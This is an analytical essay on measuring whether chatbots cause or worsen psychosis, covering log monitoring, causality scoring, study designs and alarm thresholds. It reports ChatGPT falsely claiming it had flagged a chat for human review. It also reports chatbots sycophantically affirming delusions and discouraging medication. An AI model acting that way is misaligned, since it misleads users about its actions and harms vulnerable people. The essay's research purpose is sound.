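Logs sometimes contain direct evidence of harm. In *Practical tips for reducing chatbot psychosis*, Adler (2025) analysed more than a million words of ChatGPT conversations that Allan Brooks had shared with him. For nearly a month, ChatGPT encouraged Brooks to believe that the fate of the world depended on him. OpenAI's own safety tools repeatedly flagged ChatGPT's messages.

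When Brooks realised what had happened, he asked ChatGPT to report it to OpenAI. It replied that it had marked the conversation for human review, which it could not do. He then wrote to OpenAI's support staff about severe psychological harm, and they sent instructions for changing the name ChatGPT called him and what it remembered.

A company could search chats and support requests for statements like "this chatbot made me delusional." The search would find only people who had recovered some insight, but such a statement is much stronger evidence of harm than a message about secret messages. According to its alignment blog, OpenAI already uses AI judges to look for signs of how its models' failures affected users, including complaints and subtle changes of tone. The judges' findings are inferences from text, so OpenAI would have to follow up with some of the users to learn how often the judges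 are right.

### Privacy and consent

The text of a conversation may identify the user or other people even after the user's name is removed. Cox (2026) reported in *Inside ‘Project Lily’*, based on leaked documents, that people were reading ChatGPT users' prompts to improve OpenAI's models, and that some chats contained sensitive personal information. OpenAI acknowledged that such details may remain after it anonymises a conversation, according to Tech Times UK's *OpenAI Has Hundreds of Contractors Reading Your ChatGPT Chats Under 'Project Lily'* (2026).

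Akpinar and colleagues propose analysing only the chatbot's replies, testing classifiers on synthetic or donated conversations, restricting access to the results and deleting them when no longer needed. They also warn against using a detection to judge a particular user. But a company following these rules could not find out how many users are ill or how heavily those people use the product, because that requires linking each result to an account.

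As a compromise, classifiers could produce totals for each band of use without anyone seeing a conversation, much as the OpenAI and MIT study did. Clinicians would read logs only with the user's consent, in a secure system that keeps names separate from the text. Morrin and colleagues recommend a similar arrangement for donated transcripts, linked to health records so that researchers can see who was admitted to hospital.

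Consent will bias the results if people with delusions are less willing to give it. In the example, 180 of the 278 flagged heavy users are real cases. If 30% of the real cases and 70% of the others agree, clinicians will read 54 real cases and about 69 false alarms. They will conclude that 44% of flags are real, when the true figure is 65%. Comparing the classifier scores of those who agree and those who refuse would reveal only part of this bias.

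Some users may also react badly to the request. A person who already believes someone is watching him would learn that a company had been analysing his messages. The company should therefore explain its monitoring to all users in advance, and invite both flagged and unflagged users to take part, so that an invitation does not suggest a diagnosis.

Deleting old conversations protects users' privacy but also erases the record of how a slow decline began. A company could instead keep only a weekly score for possible psychosis for each account, which would take up little space and reveal none of the text. But these scores are themselves sensitive health information that an insurer, an employer or a hostile spouse might want to see.

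### People the logs lose

People who become seriously ill may stop using the chatbot, and weekly counts then miss them. The number of cases visible in a week is roughly the number of new cases per week multiplied by the average number of weeks those users stay active. If 100 users a week develop delusions and each keeps using the chatbot for four weeks, about 400 cases are visible at any time. If an update then makes the delusions so severe that users are hospitalized after two weeks, the count falls to about 200, and the company may think the problem has halved.

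To avoid this, the company should choose a group of users at the start and follow all of them, including those who leave. An inactive account could belong to someone who has recovered, found a better chatbot, gone into hospital or died. The log looks the same in each case, so the company would need to contact a sample of these people or, with prior consent, check their health records.

Other users spread their use across products, so no single company sees all of it. ChatGPT was involved in 68% of the accounts in *Delusions and Harms Associated with AI Chatbot Use*, so its logs alone could not have covered them all. Companies could pool their records to find these users, but a shared list of people with possible delusions would seriously threaten privacy. A safer method is to ask volunteers to export their history from every chatbot they use and give it to an independent research group. Those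 exports may still be incomplete, since Moore and colleagues note that the logs people share often leave out part of their history.

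## Testing whether the chatbot contributed

Mania and early psychosis can cause sleepless, intensive chatbot use. Diel and colleagues cite research finding that people in a first episode often ask search engines about their delusional perceptions, and many people now ask a chatbot such questions instead. Heavy use and illness would therefore occur together even if chatbots had never harmed anyone.

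Because of this reverse causation, researchers have to establish whether the chatbot use or the users' state of mind came first, or find differences in use that the users' state of mind did not cause.

### Starting an illness, worsening it or supplying its content

A chatbot could contribute in three ways, which differ in what would have happened without it:

| Possible contribution | What would have happened without the chatbot | Evidence that would support it |
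|---|---|---|
| It started the illness | The person would have stayed well | No symptoms before use, and more first episodes where exposure rose for reasons unrelated to illness |
| It worsened the illness | The person would have fallen ill later, less severely or for a shorter time | Changes in conviction, sleep or treatment that follow particular conversations |
| It only supplied the content | The person would have had the same illness with different delusions | Delusions that echo the chatbot's replies, but an ordinary course of illness |

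Torous gives two examples in the Harvard Gazette. Someone who is developing schizophrenia may decide that a chatbot has supernatural powers, but would probably develop the illness even without the chatbot. A patient whose illness is under control may begin a romance with a chatbot that keeps them awake all night, and then relapse. Here the chatbot makes the illness worse through lost sleep and isolation, even if it never affirms a delusion.

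It can be hard to tell whether a chatbot started a problem or worsened one. Many people hold odd beliefs without being ill, so psychiatrists look at how preoccupied, convinced and distressed a person is. Mehta and colleagues suggest that a chatbot could turn a harmless belief into a clinical delusion by increasing preoccupation and conviction. The illness would then have begun after the chatbot use did, even though the person already held the belief.

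A chatbot can also worsen an illness by interfering with treatment. *Chatbots, delusions, and treatment failure* (Palaniyappan and Krishnadas, 2026) describes a 19-year-old man who was already receiving treatment for psychosis when his parents noticed that he was spending most evenings with a chatbot. The chatbot agreed with him that "all chemicals are poisons" and encouraged him to skip doses. His doctors switched him to long-acting injections, and his delusions weakened over about three months. But during those months he also used the chatbot less, attended weekly sessions about its limitations and saw more people in person, and any of these changes could have helped.

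### How drug safety judges a single case

Assessors of a suspected side effect ask whether it began after the patient took the drug, improved when the patient stopped, and returned when the patient resumed, and whether anything else could explain it. The Naranjo scale, published by University of Toronto researchers in 1981, combines the answers to these four questions and six others into a score. Under the scoring rules in LiverTox, a US government reference on liver injury caused by drugs, totals run from −4 to 13. The drug counts as a definite cause of the event at 9 or more, a probable cause at 5 to 8, a possible cause at 1 to 4, and a doubtful cause at 0 or less.

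The World Health Organization's system uses categories instead of points:

- **Certain:** the timing fits, the event improved on stopping, no other cause explains it and, where necessary, it returned on resuming.
- **Probable:** the timing fits, the event improved on stopping and other causes are unlikely, but nobody needs to have tested what happens on resuming.
- **Possible:** the timing fits, but an illness or another drug could also explain the event.
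- **Unlikely:** the timing makes a link improbable and there are other plausible explanations.

Two remaining categories cover reports that need more data and reports that nobody can assess.

The WHO and Naranjo methods are the two most widely used, but neither is a gold standard, according to *Comparison of agreement and rational uses of the WHO and Naranjo* (2015). Reviewers using the same method can also disagree. In one study cited by LiverTox, two reviewers applied the Naranjo scale to 225 suspected liver injuries and agreed on only 45% of them (κ = 0.17).

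The Uppsala Monitoring Centre (UMC) developed the WHO system with the national centres that report to it. UMC's *Clinical assessment* explains that a signal typically requires several reports, which UMC staff judge together using the Bradford Hill criteria. These include whether the association is strong, whether different observers find it and whether it grows with the dose.

### The woman whose delusions returned

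*You're Not Crazy* (Pierre, Gaeta and colleagues, 2025) reports the case of the woman who hoped to contact her dead brother through a chatbot. She was 26 and worked in medicine. She had depression and anxiety, and took methylphenidate, a stimulant, for attention-deficit hyperactivity disorder, but she had never had psychosis or mania.

She started using GPT-4o after a "36-hour sleep deficit" while on call. Among other things, she wanted to find an AI version of her brother that he might have left for her. During another sleepless night she pressed the chatbot to "unlock" information about him. It warned her that it could not replace him but also said that "digital resurrection tools" were emerging. Several hours later she entered a psychiatric hospital, agitated and deluded. Doctors gave her antipsychotics and stopped the stimulant. Her delusions resolved, and she went home after seven days.

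Her outpatient psychiatrist then stopped the antipsychotic and restarted the stimulant. She went back to ChatGPT, which now ran on GPT-5, and found it "much harder to manipulate". Three months after the first episode, having slept little because of air travel, she again believed she was in contact with her brother, and she also thought ChatGPT was "phishing" her. She spent three more days in hospital and recovered on the same antipsychotic.

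The sequence looks like strong evidence, since she became ill after using the chatbot, recovered in hospital and relapsed after resuming. The table scores both episodes together as one case, first at face value and then by the rules that LiverTox gives:

| Naranjo question | Points for yes / no | Face value | Strict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Are there earlier conclusive reports? | +1 / 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Did the event follow exposure? | +2 / −1 | +2 | +2 |
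| Did it improve on stopping? | +1 / 0 | +1 | 0 |
| Did it return on resuming? | +2 / −1 | +2 | 0 |
| Could other causes explain it? | −1 / +2 | −1 | −1 |
| Did it return on placebo? | −1 / +1 | 0 | 0 |
| Was there a toxic level in the blood? | +1 / 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Did severity follow the dose? | +1 / 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Had earlier exposure caused a similar reaction? | +1 / 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Is there objective evidence of the event? | +1 / 0 | +1 | +1 |
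| **Total** | | **5, probable** | **2, possible** |

Under strict scoring, her improvement earns no point because she recovered while taking an antipsychotic, and the scale excludes recovery that follows treatment of the illness. The recurrence scores 0 because it was ambiguous. By then she had stopped the antipsychotic, restarted the stimulant and lost sleep, and her second set of delusions arose largely without encouragement from ChatGPT.

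Even the two points for timing are questionable. She was already looking for something she was "supposed to find" when she opened the chatbot, and this may have been the first sign of the delusion. If assessors call the order unclear, the total drops to 0, which is rated "doubtful". Under the WHO system, "possible" fits best.

LiverTox also advises assessors to score each suspect separately and to treat the one with the highest score as the cause. On the strict reading, sleep loss and the stimulant would each score 3, one more than the chatbot, because doctors already know that both can bring on psychosis or mania. This rule is biased against new hazards, since familiar causes score higher on the first question. It also assumes that only one suspect is the cause, when several may have acted together. The chatbot may have helped to keep her awake, and sleeplessness may have made its replies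 more convincing.

Pierre and colleagues conclude from the chat logs that ChatGPT played a "facilitating or mediating role" in her first delusions, although they accept that the second episode suggests its role was more coincidental. That seems right. The logs are good evidence that the chatbot supplied some of the content of her delusions, and they make it plausible that it worsened or hastened the first episode, but they can't show that she would otherwise have stayed well. The relapse adds little evidence that the chatbot contributed, and may not meet the definition of delusion reinforcement.

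### Comparing people with themselves

With many cases, researchers can look for a pattern that no single case history could establish. Heavy users may differ from other people in their genes, childhood or personality, so a case-crossover study compares each patient with themselves at an earlier time. Traits that don't change can't explain a difference between the two times.

Here is an invented study of 100 people admitted with a first episode of psychosis. A "heavy week" is one in which a person's hours of use exceed the level at which the top 1% of users begins. In the week before admission, 40 patients had a heavy week. Twelve weeks before admission, 16 of the same patients did. Ten had heavy weeks both times and 54 had neither, so these 64 patients provide no contrast. Of the others, 30 were heavy users only in the week before admission and six only in the earlier week. The odds ratio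 is

30 / 6 = 5.0

with a 95% interval from about 2.1 to 12. On its face, heavy use multiplies the odds of admission by five.

But people rarely reach hospital on the day they fall ill. If most of these patients had been ill for about five weeks by then, they were already psychotic when they used chatbots in the week before admission. The illness alone could have made 24 more patients heavy users. Comparing each patient with themselves doesn't correct for this, because it removes only differences between people that stay constant over time.

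The usual remedy is to lag the exposure, which means ignoring the use closest to the admission and testing an earlier week instead:

| Week tested against week 12 before admission | Heavy only in the tested week | Heavy only in week 12 | Odds ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Week 1 | 30 | 6 | 5.0 (2.1 to 12) |
| Week 4 | 14 | 7 | 2.0 (0.8 to 5.0) |
| Week 8 | 8 | 7 | 1.1 (0.4 to 3.2) |

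The association has almost disappeared by week 8, before most of the patients fell ill. Reverse causation would produce this pattern, but so would a chatbot that causes harm within days. The woman in the case above seems to have been hospitalized within days of first using GPT-4o, so even a two-week lag would exclude all the use that might have harmed her. A lag can also be too short, since subtle symptoms may precede a first episode by months.

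Counting back from the first symptoms is better than counting back from the admission. A clinician who has not seen the usage record should date the first symptoms by interviewing the patient and relatives. The first delusional message in the chat log gives only the latest possible date for their onset, because the person may have held the belief for weeks before typing it. Researchers should choose several lags in advance and publish the results for all of them.

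A self-controlled case series also uses only people who became ill, but it compares how often illness begins during their heavy weeks and their other weeks. Suppose researchers follow 60 patients through a year in which each had ten heavy weeks and 42 others. If use made no difference, about 11.5 of the 60 onsets would fall in heavy weeks. If 20 did, the rate ratio would be

(20 / 10) / (40 / 42) = 2.1

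This method uses the whole year instead of two selected weeks, and it works for relapses as well as first episodes. Researchers can also check for reverse causation by counting onsets in the two weeks before each run of heavy use. A peak there suggests that the illness came first. The check can fail if relatives notice the illness only once the person is at the screen all night, because the recorded onset is then too late and the heavy use seems to have come first.

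The standard case series assumes that the event does not alter later exposure, but a psychiatric admission often does. *Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot* describes a British patient whose care plan included "no ChatGPT". If admission prevents later weeks of heavy use, the remaining heavy weeks look more dangerous than they were. Statisticians have developed versions of the method for this situation.

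General growth in chatbot use also creates a bias, because everybody's use tends to be heavier in later weeks than in earlier ones. Researchers can measure this bias in people who stayed well. If their odds ratio over the same calendar weeks is 1.2, the patients' odds ratio of 5.0 falls to 5.0 / 1.2, or about 4.2. No such correction exists for a bereavement, a drug binge or a missed prescription that coincides with heavy use, so researchers need to record these events week by week.

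### Changes in the product as natural experiments

Mania can make a man talk to a chatbot all night, but it cannot change the date on which a company releases a new model. Releases and withdrawals therefore alter what users are exposed to without regard to their mental state. For ChatGPT, the most useful dates are these:

| Date | Change | Problem for researchers |
|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | OpenAI released GPT-4o | The number of users was growing fast |
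| 27 March 2025 | Update to GPT-4o | Memory followed two weeks later |
| 10 April 2025 | Memory across chats | Another update followed two weeks later |
| 24–29 April 2025 | Release and withdrawal of the sycophantic update | It was live for less than a week |
| August 2025 | GPT-5 replaced GPT-4o as the default | Paying users got GPT-4o back |
| October 2025 | Update to replies about mental health | Press coverage was already extensive |
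| February 2026 | End of access to GPT-4o for outside software | Users of other companies' products may not know which model they had |

The March date and the exact date of the memory change come from *AI Craziness Notes*, by the blogger thezvi. He also relays Adele Lopez's observation that chatbot personas that drew users into mystical projects were much rarer before those changes. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) describes the later replacement and withdrawal of GPT-4o. The effects of three changes within about a month in spring 2025 are almost impossible to separate if patients remember only the month they fell ill.

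A staggered release is more informative, because people who have not yet received a feature show what would have happened without it. Imagine that a company switches on memory in country A in April and in country B in June. Before April, researchers select 500,000 people in each country who are in the top 1% by weekly hours, and then follow all of them through health records:

| First episodes of psychosis | February and March | April and May |
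|---|---|---|
| Country A, memory on from April | 22 | 40 |
| Country B, memory still off | 24 | 26 |

Cases in B rose by a factor of 26/24, so without memory, A would have had about 24 cases in April and May. It actually had 40, or 1.7 times as many. But the 95% interval for this ratio is about 0.8 to 3.6, so even a million heavy users may be too few for a period this short. A longer gap between the two releases would help, as would counting relapses.

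The calculation assumes that the two countries would otherwise have followed the same trend. Researchers can check whether they did in earlier months, and repeat the analysis for dates when nothing changed. They also have to keep people in their original groups. After GPT-5 became the default, users who thought of GPT-4o as a companion or therapist campaigned for its return under the slogan #keep4o, and OpenAI restored it for paying users. Comparing people who went back to GPT-4o with those who stayed on GPT-5 would mean comparing more attached users with less attached ones. It is better to compare everyone who could go back with everyone who could not, whichever model they chose. Paying users may differ from free ones, but the two groups' trends before August 2025 would show whether the difference was stable.

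Removing a model also differs from stopping a drug, because losing a companion could distress the people most attached to it. If GPT-4o had been causing delusions, new cases should have fallen once most people lost access to it. But an increase in admissions during those weeks would not show that GPT-4o had been safe, since the loss itself could have caused the increase.

#### What studies of releases have measured

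So far, researchers have mainly applied this approach to posts on Reddit, a discussion site. Dai, Garcia and colleagues (2026), in *Three Years of r/ChatGPT*, analysed 137,154 posts from December 2022 to November 2025. For each topic, they modelled its share of posts at time *t* as a line whose slope could change at any of 12 major releases:

share(*t*) = β₀ + Σ γⱼ max(0, *t* − τⱼ)

Here τⱼ is the date of release *j* and γⱼ is the change in slope after it. They refitted the model to 100 random resamples of the posts and kept the changes that appeared in at least half of them.

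Posts about using ChatGPT for mental health support, and about emotional attachment to it, began to rise almost immediately after the release of GPT-4o in May 2024. A version of the method that uses only past data would have detected the growth in emotional engagement by October 2024, about six months before the sycophantic update. This is impressive as an early warning but weaker as evidence of cause, because the model allows the trend's slope to change only on release dates, so a gradual change with another cause could appear to begin at a release. The researchers acknowledge that causal claims would need further checks and strong assumptions. People also post about what seems new or moving to them, and a post about attachment does not describe an illness.

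*Large Language Lovers* (2026) examined posts about AI companions before and after the release of GPT-5. Posts reacting to changes in the model rose at once (*d* = 0.85, where *d* is the change in standard deviations), while posts sharing creative work fell (*d* = −0.69). A release can therefore, within days, change what people write, whether or not it changes their health. Hospital admissions are a safer outcome to measure than posts or voluntary reports, although publicity can also influence a psychiatrist's notes.

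Growth in use is the other main rival explanation. It could account for the rise in Vanderbilt's recorded cases after GPT-4o's release and may have contributed to the mid-2025 cluster of onsets in *Delusions and Harms Associated with AI Chatbot Use*. Following a fixed group of accounts removes the effect of new users joining, but not of existing users talking longer. If a more agreeable model makes them talk longer, the extra hours are part of the model's effect, and researchers should not adjust for them.

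### Randomised tests among heavy users

A company can remove much of this uncertainty by assigning a change to users at random. It could test a safer model against the current one, so that nobody receives anything worse than the current model. It could also test reminders to take a break after, for example, two hours of conversation.

The two changes test different explanations. If safer replies reduce delusions, affirmation was probably part of the problem. If reminders reduce them, lost sleep or time spent chatting may matter more. One trial could test each change, and whether they work better together, by randomly assigning participants to four groups: neither change, safer replies only, reminders only, or both.

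The trial should concentrate on people who were heavy users before it began. Suppose, as in the earlier example of a doubled risk, that the top 1% of users by weekly hours have 54 first episodes per 100,000 people a year instead of 27. Suppose also that the new model removes the whole excess. To have an 80% chance of detecting this, a trial would need to follow about 87,000 of these users in each of two groups for a year. About nine million ChatGPT users are in the top 1%. A trial that sampled all users at random would need about 580 million people in each group, because the difference in rates between the groups would be a hundredth as large.

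Researchers must compare everyone who entered the trial as a heavy user, including those who later cut down. Suppose 10,000 heavy users get reminders and 10,000 don't, and the reminders have no effect on illness, so 100 people in each group become ill. Half of the 9,900 well people who get reminders cut down and are no longer heavy users, while the ill people ignore the reminders. If researchers then count only people who are still heavy users, they will find 100 cases among 5,050 people with reminders (2%) and 100 among 10,000 without (1%), and the reminders will wrongly appear to double the risk.

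Because first episodes are so rare, a company might prefer to measure a more common outcome, such as several weeks of delusional conversation. If 2% of heavy users show this and safer replies reduce it to 1.5%, about 11,000 people per group would be enough to detect the difference. But this measure depends on what people tell the chatbot. A man whose chatbot begins to question his beliefs may stop mentioning them, or take them to a competitor's chatbot, and he would wrongly appear to have improved in the logs. The trial therefore also needs interviews or health records for everyone in the original groups, including people who close their accounts. The clinicians who judge the outcomes should not know who received which version.

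A randomised trial would avoid reverse causation, because random assignment does not depend on who is falling ill. It would measure only the effect of the change being tested, not the effect of chatbots as a whole. For example, if safer replies made no difference, the chatbot might still do harm by keeping people awake. As of early December 2026, no company appears to have published such a trial with psychosis as the outcome.

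### Chat logs linked to clinical records

To establish the order of events, researchers need dated conversations and dated symptoms for the same person. The most detailed published example is the British case of substance-induced mania, in which a man in his thirties with no psychiatric history gave his doctors a complete transcript of one long discussion with GPT-4o. The discussion began after he had taken psilocybin, ketamine, cocaine and alcohol at an event, and it continued until he was in the emergency department. He slept for about five hours over six nights.

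The chatbot advised the patient to get enough sleep and not to leave his job without a plan, but it also told him that his brain was "finally unboxed" and discouraged him from taking olanzapine, an antipsychotic. He declined olanzapine, citing the chatbot's advice. This is better evidence that the chatbot interfered with his treatment than that it started his mania, which his doctors thought was more likely caused by the drugs he had already taken. He improved over two weeks in hospital with olanzapine, more sleep and no ChatGPT, so we can't tell how much each of these helped. Later he gave another model the same prompt, and it suggested seeing a doctor. Researchers could repeat this test systematically by running saved messages through several models. This would show how the replies differ, but not what the patient would have done after reading them.

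Larger collections have less clinical information. The 19 people whose logs Moore and colleagues studied had themselves reported being harmed. Journalists had corroborated some of the events, but the study did not link the logs to medical records.

*Depression Symptoms and Relational Patterns in 187k ChatGPT Histories* linked the histories of 766 people to a depression questionnaire. ChatGPT agreed uncritically slightly more often with the 195 people who had at least moderate symptoms, but the difference was not robust to adjustment for topic, model and other factors. These people may have brought it more of the problems on which it tends to agree with any user. The study could not show whether symptoms or use came first, because the questionnaire covered only the two weeks before the survey, while the histories went back much further.

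The researchers also could not reliably identify people with symptoms from their language. Of the people their best model flagged at its default setting, 34% had symptoms, compared with 25% of the whole sample, and the model found fewer than half of the people with symptoms. A company therefore could not use such a model to decide who had been harmed.

A study at the University of California, San Francisco, and Stanford University should provide what these collections lack. The researchers plan to compare patients' chat logs with their mental health history and treatment records, as López González reported when the university announced the project in January 2026. The team was still inviting patients from the university's psychiatric clinics, according to the autumn issue of UCSF Magazine, which gave no results. Because the participants will all be patients, the study will include few heavy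 users who stayed well, and it can't measure how much heavy use raises the risk of a first episode. But if clinicians date the symptoms carefully, it could show whether patients tend to become more convinced of a belief after a chatbot affirms it, or were already convinced when they first brought it up.

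## Acting on a signal, and who must be told

### From a signal to a decision

A signal is only a reason to investigate. Drug regulators first check whether the signal is real, then decide how urgent it is, assess the evidence, choose an action, and later find out whether the action worked.

Suppose a chatbot company receives 14 reports of delusions in the ten days after an update, instead of the usual four. In the first stage, validation, staff remove three duplicates, four reports of delusions that began before the update, and two that don't meet the case definition. The remaining five can't be compared with the usual four, because those had not been validated. When staff check past reports in the same way, they find about 1.5 valid cases in a normal ten days. At that rate, the chance of five or more is about 2%, so the signal is still worth pursuing.

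The company also has 60 reports that a new voice feature keeps people up at night. The delusion signal should come first, although it involves only five people, because two of them are in hospital and the company can restore the old version the same day. It doesn't yet know what to change about the voice feature.

To assess the signal, staff can compare accounts randomly chosen to receive the update with accounts that did not receive it, read logs with consent, and ask clinics about recent patients. This can take weeks, and the company should not always wait. The more harm a mistake would do, the more evidence it needs. A rollback takes little effort and can be reversed, so even a one-in-five chance that the update is putting people in hospital may justify it. The company needs much better evidence before telling a man's mother that he may be delusional, because that is hard to undo.

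Companies can easily misjudge whether an action worked, because they act when the figures are unusually bad, and such figures tend to improve by themselves. If about 1,000 heavy users are flagged in an average week and 1,100 in a bad one, the next week's count will probably be close to 1,000 even if the company does nothing. A company can test a fix more fairly by applying it to accounts in random order over several days and comparing the accounts that have it with those still waiting. It should also decide beforehand which figure ought to fall, and by when.

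### Why frequent checks need a stopping boundary

Weekly checks find problems sooner than annual ones, but each check is another chance for a false alarm. If a team runs a separate test on each week's data with a 5% error rate, the chance of at least one false alarm in a year is 1 − 0.95⁵², or 93%. Testing the running total every week lowers that chance to about one in three, because successive totals overlap.

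The Vaccine Safety Datalink, a network of American health-care organisations that works with the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, has used sequential tests to deal with this problem since the 2000s. Its analysts set a stopping boundary in advance, a number of cases that rises as monitoring goes on. They set it high enough that the count will rarely cross it by chance at any point.

A simple version compares two hypotheses: that the risk is at its background level, and that it has doubled. If we expected *E* cases by now and have seen *c*, the data are

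2^*c* × e^(−*E*)

times as likely under the second hypothesis as under the first. The team raises an alarm when this ratio reaches 20. If the risk has not changed, the chance that the ratio ever gets there is at most 5%, however often the team looks, for the same reason that fair bets rarely turn $1 into $20. Taking logarithms gives the boundary:

*c* ≥ (*E* + 3.0) / 0.69

The Datalink's analysts have often used a variant that does not assume the rate has doubled. It tests the background rate against whatever increase best fits the data, using the statistic *c* ln(*c*/*E*) − (*c* − *E*), and needs a slightly higher boundary.

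Here is the simple version for a group of clinics whose areas include 75,000 of a chatbot's heaviest 1% of users by weekly hours. At 27 per 100,000, these users would have about 20 first episodes of psychosis a year:

| Months of monitoring | Expected cases | Alarm in a single test | Alarm in the sequential test | Average if the risk doubled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 5 | 10 | 12 | 10 |
| 6 | 10 | 16 | 19 | 20 |
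| 9 | 15 | 23 | 26 | 30 |
| 12 | 20 | 29 | 34 | 40 |

If 24 cases had occurred after nine months, a team that had planned only one test would raise an alarm, but a team that had been checking all along would keep watching, because frequent checking requires a few more cases before an alarm. If the risk had doubled, the sequential test would have roughly a 90% chance of raising an alarm within the year, typically after four or five months.

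The 5% guarantee depends on the expected number being right. If heavy users' true background rate is 1.5 times the assumed one, the ratio will grow without limit and the alarm will eventually sound even if the chatbot is harmless. Since Buck and Maheux found more psychosis risk among frequent AI users, a rate taken from the general population would be a poor choice. The team could use the same band's rate from the previous year instead, but the test would then detect only changes, because any existing harm would be part of the baseline.

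### One design for 100 million weekly users

Consider an invented service with 100 million weekly users, a million of whom are in the top 1% by hours over the past 28 days. Its monitoring could combine these checks:

| When | What the team checks | What triggers action | What it would miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Daily | Reports of admission, arrest, serious injury or death | One probable case goes to a clinician the same day | People with nobody to report for them |
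| Daily during a release | Share of the top 1% flagged by the classifier, new version against old | A 10% increase after a week | Harms common to both versions, and symptoms nobody types |
| Weekly | Reports by model version and band of use | The betting test reaches its target | Harms that reporters blame on something else |
| Weekly | First episodes at 20 early psychosis clinics that question every new patient | The sequential boundary | Small increases in risk, relapses, and people who never reach a clinic |
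| Quarterly | 5,000 logs read by clinicians, and a panel of 40,000 volunteers | A clear rise in delusions or severe sleep loss in the top 1% | People who refuse to take part |

The release check first sends each new version to a random 5% of accounts, or five million, including 50,000 heavy users. If the classifier normally flags 2.8% of these heavy users, as in the earlier example, it will flag about 1,390 in a week, and chance will usually move that figure by no more than about 75. A 10% increase would add 139, which is clearly more than the usual variation. Among all five million accounts, the classifier flags about 53,000, and an extra 139 would be too few to distinguish from chance. A company that already runs A/B tests could add this comparison with very little extra work.

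The panel would follow 20,000 adults from the top 1% and 20,000 from the rest, even if they leave the service. At the background rate, the heavy users would have only about five first episodes a year, far too few to test, so the panel would measure more common changes, such as lost sleep or weeks of delusional conversation, and establish which came first. The log review is the expensive part. If two clinicians each spend half an hour on every log, 5,000 logs take 5,000 hours every quarter, or full-time work for about ten clinicians.

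The 20 clinics would serve areas containing 7.5 million of the service's users, including the 75,000 heavy users in the table of boundaries. This part of the design is slow and could miss small increases in risk. If heavy use raised the risk by 20% instead of doubling it, the sequential test would probably never raise an alarm, because it favours the doubling hypothesis only when cases exceed the expected number by more than about 44%. Psychiatric emergency departments in the same areas should use the same questions to find manic patients whom the clinics miss.

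A named safety lead on duty should be able to pause a release or order a rollback within the hour, without asking the teams responsible for growth. A mistaken pause or rollback would set the company back a few days. A committee with a majority of outside members should have to approve releasing the version again, and the company should log every threshold crossed, including those it didn't act on. Good user ratings should never override a safety threshold, the way they overrode expert testers' doubts about the GPT-4o update of April 2025.

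Rolling back a faulty model does not necessarily restore the user's situation. Anything the chatbot stored about a user's delusion while the faulty version was live can still shape the restored version's replies, so the company may have to quarantine those stored items too.

Even if every part worked, the design would be poor at detecting harm to light users, harm to people who divide their time among several companies' chatbots, and harm that builds up over years. It would detect a bad update far more reliably than a product that had always been slightly dangerous.

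### What the possible actions can achieve

No published trial has shown that any action by a chatbot company prevents delusions. The existing evidence is about what chatbots write, how people use them, or how similar measures have worked elsewhere.

Withdrawing a model is the quickest way to end exposure, and OpenAI took about 24 hours to do it in 2025. Nobody has published figures on whether users who had become deluded then recovered. A person who believes he is a prophet may keep believing it even after the chatbot becomes less enthusiastic. Withdrawal also deprives users who valued the model, as the campaign to bring back GPT-4o showed.

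Changes to memory and long conversations are more selective. Findings on memory by Bensal and colleagues suggest that a company could limit what carries over between conversations. It could also have a second model, which has not read the conversation, judge whether the latest reply makes sense, an idea suggested by Mehta and colleagues' findings on chatbots' consistency with their own earlier messages. Both ideas are plausible but untested on people who are ill, and a chatbot that forgets everything is less useful to a novelist or a programmer.

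Break reminders are the easiest measure to introduce, but users can probably ignore them more easily than any other. Someone who talks to a chatbot for 14 hours and gets a reminder every three hours will dismiss four of them. Gambling sites have used pop-up messages for years, and a meta-analysis by Bjørseth and colleagues (2021) found moderate short-term effects on behaviour. Those effects probably don't carry over to a man in a manic episode, who may feel no need for rest. A reminder could still help him earlier, when he is only staying up too late.

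Hard time limits are harder to dismiss. From July 2027, a California law described below will require companion chatbots to stop a minor's session after an hour by default. Researchers could use this as a natural experiment by comparing 17-year-olds with 18-year-olds in California before and after that date. Psychosis is rare at that age, so sleep and total use would be more practical outcomes. If companies apply the limits nationwide, minors in other states can't serve as a comparison group.

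Contacting the user, or someone the user trusts, is the most direct action and has the least evidence to support it. It should depend on a choice the user made while well. Some psychiatric patients already write advance statements about whom to call if they relapse, and a chatbot could offer users the same option when they open an account. A waiting period of about a week before a user can remove the contact would help if the user comes to believe that the contact is plotting against them.

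#### What these actions cost users

If a service with 100 million users ran the classifier from the earlier example and wrote to a relative after every flag, it would send alarming messages to relatives of a million people who were not deluded. Even if it wrote only about the top 1%, it would make 9,800 such mistakes. A clinician should therefore review each case before anyone outside the company hears of it.

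A correct flag can also do harm. The trusted person may be a controlling partner, and someone could lose a job over a record of possible psychosis. People who know that the company watches for signs of illness may stop telling the chatbot about suicidal thoughts. They would then get less help, and the logs would show fewer signs of harm.

Limits on use also mainly affect people who are well. If 2% of the top 1% of users are harmed, restricting the whole group affects 49 unharmed people for each harmed one. Zhao and colleagues found that people who gave up AI became slightly less lonely, so a modest limit may do the average user little harm. But a few people could benefit greatly from AI without much effect on the average, just as a few could be badly harmed. In the Danish records, constructive use was nearly as common as possible harm, and a housebound person may rely on long conversations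 that a healthy student would not miss. Some restricted users will also move to a competitor with weaker safeguards and disappear from the first company's figures.

These drawbacks are a reason to start with changes that don't single anyone out, such as making replies less sycophantic, and to contact outsiders only when a case is severe and well supported by evidence.

### What California requires

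California's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025) regulates companion chatbots, which it defines as AI systems that give human-like responses and can meet a user's social needs. This definition depends on what a system can do, so it probably includes general chatbots that remember their users. It excludes bots used only for purposes such as customer service or productivity. Operators must keep a protocol for preventing suicidal and self-harm content, and refer users who express suicidal thoughts to crisis services. They must also remind known minors every three hours to take a break.

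From 1 July 2027, operators must report each year to the state's Office of Suicide Prevention on the number of crisis referrals they issued in the previous calendar year and their protocols for detecting and responding to suicidal thoughts. The office will publish data from these reports. The law also requires evidence-based methods for measuring suicidal thoughts but gives no guidance on which methods are suitable, as Daily Journal's *SB 243 new safety rules for AI companion chatbots* points out.

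These reports will reveal little about tail harms. They do not count delusions. The number of referrals will not show how many people received them, and it will rise if a company gets better at detecting risk. The statute says a report "shall include only" the listed information, so an operator cannot voluntarily add a breakdown by hours of use.

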